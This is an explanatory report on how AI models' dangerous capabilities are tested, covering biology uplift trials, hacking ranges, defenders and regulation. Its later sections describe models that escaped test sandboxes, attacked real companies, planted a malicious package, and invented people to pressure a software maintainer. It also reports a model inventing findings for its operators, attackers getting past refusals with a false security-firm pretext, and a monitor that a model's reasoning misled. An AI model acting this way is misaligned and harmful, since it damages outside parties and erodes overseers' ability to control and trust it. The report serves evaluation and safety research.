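A strong model can now build some of its own tools. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold where it could write and run code. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. Palisade's researchers, by contrast, had installed suitable tools by hand. Testers of a newer model may need to provide little more than a place to run code and a good memory, but a test that leaves out either could still miss much of what the model can do.

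Some hacking tests have also become too easy to show whether better equipment helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so no scaffold could improve on it there. Astra scored 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Evaluators need tests like this, where the model still fails often enough for an improvement to be visible.

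### Giving the tester the attacker's equipment

A realistic test simulating a novice attacker would use products and scaffolds that anyone can get, with their normal settings. Simulating a criminal group would take a few weeks of work on the scaffold and enough computing to find where more attempts stop helping. A large AI developer could afford both. The Princeton budget was so small that a developer could hardly cite cost as a reason to omit such a test.

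An attacker's time is harder to match because a developer usually has to finish its tests before release, while an attacker can use the model for as long as it remains available and adopt better scaffolds as they appear. Evaluators can repeat the test when a much better scaffold comes out, but until then they need a safety margin. The gains on InterCode and ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a margin of a few points would be too small for a model tested only in a basic scaffold.

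## The skill of the person using the model

Even with a good scaffold and a large budget, people get little from a model if they ask the wrong questions or cannot recognise a bad answer. An expert testing a model in biology will notice a missing step and ask about it, while a novice may carry on without it. An evaluation run by experts can therefore overstate what a novice could do with the model.

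### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial deals with this problem by testing people like the intended attacker. Researchers randomly assign them to two groups and give both the same task, time and materials. One group has AI and the internet, and the control group has only the internet. Without a control group, the researchers would credit the AI with what a determined novice could have learned from textbooks and videos. They also choose the main outcome in advance, so they cannot pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

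Researchers can express the result in two ways:

difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the difference is two percentage points and the risk ratio is 3. The difference seems small for one person, but if a thousand people tried, about thirty would succeed instead of ten.

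There is no agreed figure for how much uplift is meaningful, and developers' thresholds mostly rely on words such as "meaningfully". The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* attempts to quantify the risk. The forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

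### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

The Multics report was also explicit about skill, but its authors estimated the figure of nine months' experience from their own work. Hong and colleagues recruited novices who fitted their description, though these were not typical members of the public: 81% were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, against a norm of 100.

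The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. All had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

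The five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group did so.

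| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
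| Measuring RNA (additional task) | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. The confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and every interval in the table includes 1.

AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. That comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so the two groups may be less comparable than random assignment originally made them. Comparing several tasks also raised the chance that at least one would show a difference by luck.

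Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who got far in a task is counted at every step along the way. But it suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress, even if few finished.

### Effects the trial was too small to exclude

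The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) expected 12% and 27%. Only nine people completed the tasks, which left very little data for comparing the groups.

Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. By a standard sample-size calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

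The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

Mid-2025 AI might therefore have more than doubled a novice's chance of success, or slightly reduced it. Every interval in the table excludes the fivefold uplift that forecasters linked to a doubling of outbreak risk, so the trial is good evidence against an effect that large but weak evidence against a moderate one.

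### Assisted novices on written tests

Tests on a computer gave a very different impression. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3, answering without a novice operating it, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could get similar results by using AI. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds mostly did one longer computer task each, with or without AI.

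AI raised the novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

On one virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the test did not compare novices with experts who had the same help. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

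The written results come from ten people. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices.

AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where the novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so there was much less for AI to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Still, the result fits the idea that AI helps most when the difficulty is finding information.

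### Why the two kinds of evidence diverge

Laboratory work takes physical skill, which a written answer doesn't show. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye are probably easier to learn from video than from text. But physical skill can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

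Choosing materials was a larger obstacle. Cloning required the right DNA fragments and chemicals, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group made its first requests sooner but was no quicker to request the correct materials. Only 12 of its 77 members completed the cloning, so no more than 12 could have completed all three core tasks, however much AI helped with the other two. On a written test, by contrast, a model can make up for weakness in one topic with strength in another.

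The AI group was also faster at cell culture, a task participants had to pass before they could attempt virus production. Half of the AI group had succeeded after 31 days, and half of the control group after 45 days. In a longer trial, the AI group's faster progress might have led to more completed tasks, or the control group might have caught up.

Mistakes are also more serious in a laboratory, where they can waste days of work, than on a written test, where they lose some marks. Assisted novices can make these mistakes with confidence. When Zhang and colleagues asked them how confident they were, those who said 100% scored only about 45% on average.

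### Newer models, better users and mixed teams

The trial's models are now well out of date. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a METR article by a researcher who helped run the trial. The article proposes a large trial about twice a year, with written tests for each new model in between. This could work for hosted models, because a developer can strengthen their safeguards if a trial finds a problem. The finding would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

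The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a leading written test. METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year.

Another reply is that the participants did not use AI well enough. Some barely used it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that practice makes no difference.

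The computer-only study gives this reply more support. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the assisted novices' 25.3%. The novices evidently failed to use much of what the models could do. A real novice might fail too, but could also have months to practise or use better tools that other people had built. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

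The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a supply of materials, safety training and models without filters, which gave them clear advantages over a real novice attacker. But they could not ask anyone for help, study at home or work as a team. Under the realism guideline, all of these would count as differences from the attacker, and nobody has measured whether the advantages and restrictions cancel out.

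A real group may also include someone with laboratory training, who could do the physical work and notice when the model recommended the wrong materials. AI could then fill the gaps in that person's knowledge. The trial did not test such a group, so its result cannot rule out a large uplift for one. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight.

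### How Anthropic judged its late-2026 models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and each assumes a different user. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said it was somewhat uncertain. Later that month Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way, partly because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The CB-1 judgements don't contradict the laboratory trial, which used models about a year older.

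Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided it had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from tests in which teams, some of them experts, used the model on two difficult research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

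The time savings are estimates, not measurements against a control group. The laboratory trial gives some reason to distrust such estimates. As the trial went on, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

An expert's results with Mythos in these tests are also a poor guide to what a novice could get from Fable, the public version, because Fable has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

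Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. He expects someone to find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses one day, causing a sudden jump in what the models can do. He writes of Anthropic's tests, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His doubt is reasonable, since Project Naptime showed how much a new scaffold can improve an unchanged model's results. The need for laboratory work would probably slow a similar improvement in biology, but it would have less effect on the parts of weapon design that people can do on a computer.

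## Realistic targets, defenders and the risk to outside systems

The Air Force team attacked a machine that other people were using, and the team's ground rule was to avoid being noticed by the staff. In most AI hacking tests, nobody else uses the target and nobody is looking for an intruder. A model that would set off alarms within minutes on a company network can therefore score as well as one that would stay hidden for months.

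Evaluators have begun to use more realistic targets, partly because the best models now solve most of the easy ones. This has created a new risk to outside systems. During 2026, models under test broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

### Puzzles, ranges and live networks

Puzzles like those in InterCode are the least realistic targets. Each one usually runs in its own container and has a known solution, so it is easy to repeat and score. But the attacker does not have to choose a target or find a way from one machine to the next. The attacker also knows there is a flaw to find, and in one of the Naptime tests that information alone raised a model's score sharply.

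A cyber range joins several machines into a network. The model has to move between them, collecting passwords and access rights. However, the network usually has no employees, no security staff and no ordinary traffic for the model to hide in.

A live network has all of these, along with thousands of machines that are useless to the attacker. Tests on a live network are hard to repeat because the owner will fix whatever the testers find. A mistake can also interrupt other people's work or expose their data.

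### The UK institute's range results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out the initial break-in. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation with industrial equipment.

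The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 of 32 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None |
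| Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | Not given | 3 of 10 | Not given |

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

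None of these tests had defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active monitoring to its tests, along with staff or software that respond to intrusions.

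### Adding a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack four networks, with and without AI defenders. The table gives the results with Opus 4.6 also defending. For the first two networks, it shows the most effective arrangements, in which defenders controlled every machine.

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
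|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 machines in about 12 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions | No machines in about 7 hours |

The zeros overstate how well the defenders did. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. Doing this at a real company would have stopped its business as well as the attack, but the test counted only flags. When a defender protected just one machine in that network, the attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags.

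In the last row, the attacker had much less time when the defender was present. In one four-hour session without a defender, the attacker took only three machines. The researchers also tried a weaker defender, which put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack. The attacker still made no progress, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. So the active defender may have contributed much less than the drop from 16 machines to none suggests.

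The company network is more informative, because the attacker succeeded despite real opposition. The defender changed the passwords of the network's users but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the new passwords in the records and took control of the network's accounts. The defence tripled the time the attack took and roughly halved the number of machines lost.

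In each case the defender knew the whole network, and on the last two networks in the table it had a 30-minute head start. Real defenders know their own networks but seldom know that an attack is half an hour away. The study has only a few runs, and several of its researchers work for security companies, including the one that supplied those last two networks. It does not give evaluators a way to correct AISI's scores.

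### Whether anyone notices

The attacker in these experiments was noisy. On the company network, the defender detected 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. In the linked organisations, it found more than 4,000 alerts within 32 minutes. A human spy who behaved like this would have broken the Multics ground rule even if nobody had stopped the attack.

*StealthBench* (2026) tests this behaviour directly, using eight models and 14 tasks. A panel of three language models judges whether the attacker left passwords exposed, damaged things unnecessarily or made too much noise. The study also documents agents making such mistakes after their operators explicitly told them not to. The judges agreed well about exposed passwords but less well about noise, so a real alarm system would give better evidence about noise.

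AISI had such a system when it tested its own research platform in 2026. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff let models attack a copy of the platform that had the same alarms but no real data or users. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One found a five-step route to other people's data for less than £150 in computing costs.

A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive actions, such as repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. Whether an AI attacker is detected therefore depends heavily on the target's monitoring, and even a conspicuous attacker could satisfy the Multics rule against an organisation with poor alarms.

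Leaving out defenders inflates a score most when the attacker needs one particular, well-monitored target. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker who lost access after the first failure would have about a 30% chance, or less if alarms also stopped some runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

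The same score may be fairly accurate for a criminal group that can search for neglected networks and abandon any that are actively defended. Evaluators need defenders only for the stages in which the attacker interacts with the target, not for those the attacker can rehearse on a copy.

### AI agents on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic public comparison between AI agents and people. Both attacked a working university network, with access to about 8,000 machines and the permissions of an ordinary student. Each of the ten professionals received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others and a separate step checks their findings, and judged it on its first ten hours of work.

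The better version of ARTEMIS used a mixture of models and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid. The scoring rewarded severe and technically difficult findings, and ARTEMIS would have come third if ranked only by the number of valid findings. The top professional submitted 13 findings, all valid.

This version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The $18 an hour mentioned in the study's abstract was for a version using only GPT-5. That version came seventh, and nearly half of its findings were false.

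ARTEMIS was more prone to false reports than the professionals. It once reported logging in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. Because it struggled with graphical interfaces, it also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But its use of text commands helped it break into an old server that the professionals abandoned when their browsers would not open its page.

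ARTEMIS's ability to manage a long search also helped GPT-5 much more on the live university network than on single puzzles. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler scaffold, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the network, it scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in the simpler scaffold.

However, this live test did not meet the Multics rule either, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. People and agents had the same advantage, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute results. The ranking could still change if detection counted against participants, because nobody measured which people or agents would have been caught. The study's models are also well over a year behind those of late 2026.

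### A real espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the attacks succeeded. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (Paul, Weiss), Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests.

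This gave them advantages that tests at the time usually lacked. They could choose among real organisations, many of which may have had ordinary weaknesses such as reused passwords. They could continue the campaign after failing against one target, and people could step in when the model needed direction. Lin and colleagues point out that leading models were scoring around 50% or less on hacking tests while criminals and states were already using them successfully. Tests without defenders can therefore overestimate what a model can do alone but still underestimate what a skilled group can do with it.

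Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that Claude often exaggerated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, much as Lin and colleagues had to check those of ARTEMIS.

An agent at MIT had to hide from the staff who ran the target, but someone using a hosted model must also hide from the model's developer. Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the operators' accounts. The same attack could be easier to conceal with a slightly weaker open-weight model, because the attacker would not have to hide from its developer.

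Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations, including cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such reports can confirm that real attackers use a technique, but not how often it succeeds, because they leave out operations that Anthropic missed.

### How tests reached real victims

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic responded by searching its own records for similar cases. It initially found three, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it disclosed a fourth in September.

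All four happened during hacking puzzles that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions said which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access, no worse than in the other cases by Anthropic's preliminary judgement |
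| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Took login credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

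The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, even though Claude had not tried to hide what it was doing. These are only two cases, but they are a reason not to assume that a real target always has an alert defender.

Anthropic first described the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which Claude reasonably believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after a closer study found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

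AISI's incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately connected its models to the internet so that they would have the same access as a capable human attacker and could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in July. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

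In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the outcome sometimes depended on one person's vigilance. Errors in some instructions had led the agents to think the task had no permitted solution, but agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

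Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, tighter network controls on its ranges, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it first found signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes later changes, including stronger isolation and new requirements for outside partners. METR is independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents.

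### Permission, scope and stopping rules

An ordinary penetration test also puts real systems at risk, so the owner and the testers agree on limits before it begins. The owner gives permission and usually promises not to take action against testers who follow the rules. The testers may attack only the machines listed in the scope. Stopping rules define when they must halt and who can order them to. The Multics team set itself a rule against causing harm, but its attacks still crashed the MIT machine.

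Lin and colleagues applied these rules to AI agents. The university's policy protected participants who reported flaws responsibly, and the test was limited to a fixed list of 12 sections of its network. The researchers prohibited phishing and anything likely to destroy data, lock accounts or interrupt services. One researcher watched each agent continuously while a member of the IT staff watched the network. They could end the agent's program, shut down its computer or disconnect it. The researchers reported no activity outside the permitted scope.

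Neither Anthropic nor AISI had comparable arrangements when their incidents began. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope might have prevented its cases. Such instructions would have helped, but they are not enough for a model that explains away inconvenient evidence. Network controls should also make forbidden systems unreachable, even if the model ignores its instructions.

A human observer or a second model can then watch for attempts to cross those limits. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents and found that its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the victims were simulated. Monitors should therefore also check which systems the model is actually contacting.

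### What a sealed test can still measure

Evaluators can make a test much more realistic without connecting it to the internet. They can supply copies of the software and tools an attacker would download, add simulated employees and install commercial alarm systems. They can then measure how far a model gets, how long it takes and when it triggers an alarm. A test network of this kind, called a cyber range, still needs strong isolation. When defenders blocked the attackers in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments, some attackers attacked the computers running the range.

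An organisation's own code is another safe, realistic target. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how British officials used AI for a month to search nine public bodies' published code, at a cost of £13,000. They identified 407 possible weaknesses, some of which other protections already covered, and people checked the results. This tests whether a model can find real flaws, but not whether it could exploit them undetected.

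Sealed tests can also reveal some reckless behaviour. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It is harder to know whether a model would do the same to real victims. Anthropic tested two newer models in a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident. They took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In each of those runs, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

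A sealed test also cannot measure how a real security team would react. For that, evaluators need an organisation that agrees to let them attack its working network. A few managers can know about the test while the security staff do not, as in many ordinary penetration tests. The agent would then have to avoid detection, as the attackers did in the Multics evaluation. The evaluators would need to watch the agent throughout and be able to disconnect it at once.

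## What policies and the law require, and what evaluations do

In CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo could not run a program or write out its reasoning, and it scored far below what it could do with ordinary tools. Testing for dangerous capabilities this way would provide little evidence about real attackers. European rules now call for much more, and the three developers that report most about their methods give their models tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts, but they seldom report fine-tuning a model to make it better at the harmful task.

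### The European standard

The most specific rule is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which already included GPT-4.

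Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk that the test brings out too little of what the model can do, or that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. Its examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the scaffold, the tools, the rate limits and the computing power the model uses while it works.

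It also requires developers, at a minimum, to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario they are examining, and to match the way they expect people to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in their own products. A dangerous-capability test run like the official ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-5.6 Sol would fail the second requirement, because ordinary ChatGPT users had better settings than the testers did.

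The first condition resembles the realism guideline, but the Code rules out only handicaps, while the guideline also rules out advantages. A developer that gave expert testers a helpful-only model and a huge computing budget would comply with the Code even if the scenario concerned a novice with an ordinary account.

Developers also write the scenarios themselves. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of them in appropriate detail, and has no equivalent of RAND's five levels of attacker. Suppose a developer writes one scenario about a novice and another about a crime syndicate. A ready-made scaffold and a few days of testing might be enough to match the novice, but matching the syndicate would take custom scaffolds, far more computing and probably some fine-tuning. If the developer left out the syndicate scenario, the lighter test could satisfy the appendix. The Code discourages this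 by requiring developers to consider the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, as well as the chance that someone steals the model or removes its safeguards.

Another appendix covers the resources testers need. They should have adequate access to the model, which may include the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one. They should also have enough computing power for long runs, parallel attempts and repeats, and engineers who can find software faults and refusals that artificially lower a score.

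The only figure given for testing time is that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most tests, but RAND's crime syndicate has several months. In hacking, testers can make up some of the difference by running many attempts in parallel. That would not help much in a biology laboratory, because the cells would still take the same time to grow.

Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, time and computing power. They can skip this step only if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if they searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable.

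These requirements apply to the full assessment that a developer completes before it puts a model on the European market. Lighter checks at other times, such as automated tests, do not have to meet them. However, attackers can adopt better scaffolds after release. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer must repeat the full assessment if its reasons for judging the risk acceptable no longer hold. A new scaffold that sharply raised a model's scores could presumably make a repeat necessary. The developer's risk limits must also include a safety margin for weak elicitation, though the Code does not specify its size.

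### How binding the Code is

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Developers can follow the Code to show that they have done so. CSET describes the Code's main attraction as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act.

The Code's first objective, however, includes the warning that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so regulators could still find a signatory's tests inadequate. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way, and CSET expects the Code to show how much rigour regulators will want. When the Code came out, Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support.

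The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission has been able to enforce them for only four months, since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information, obtaining access to a model or recalling it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

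### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and summarise the results when they release a new model. The law does not require them to match an attacker's scaffold, budget or training methods. They must follow their own frameworks, however, so the law requires realistic elicitation only from developers whose frameworks promise it.

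New York came closer to regulating the tests themselves. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to describe how they would test whether someone could misuse or modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software. These cover much of what an attacker can change. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act made it more like California's law.

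The New York act and a similar Illinois law both take effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor could check whether a developer tested a model as it had promised, even if the law set no standard for the test.

### Anthropic's changing commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from adversaries. It argued that specific methods go out of date, and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer.

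Anthropic's own record also shows that a commitment doesn't guarantee good tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of its first year under the policy found that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques", including letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much, but a novice could easily use these techniques.

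Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the fullest commitment. To show that a model was below a threshold, researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from it, even with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to assume that an attacker might get around the safeguards or steal the weights, so they had to test the model without safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting would add. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

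Version 2.2 described the realistic attacker only roughly. A footnote referred to a "moderately resourced group" that did not build large amounts of special infrastructure or use confidential information, which fits a criminal group better than a state. Anthropic also wanted a safety margin in case someone retrained the model through its fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after the test, but admitted that such effects were very hard to estimate.

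The same policy assumed a different attacker for testing safeguards. It required Anthropic to show that people with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously harmful help from the public product.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no elicitation clause. Anthropic probably removed the clause when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, since none of the later changes it lists concern elicitation. Anthropic still promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is dangerous, including through capability evaluations, but the policy does not specify what the testers must have.

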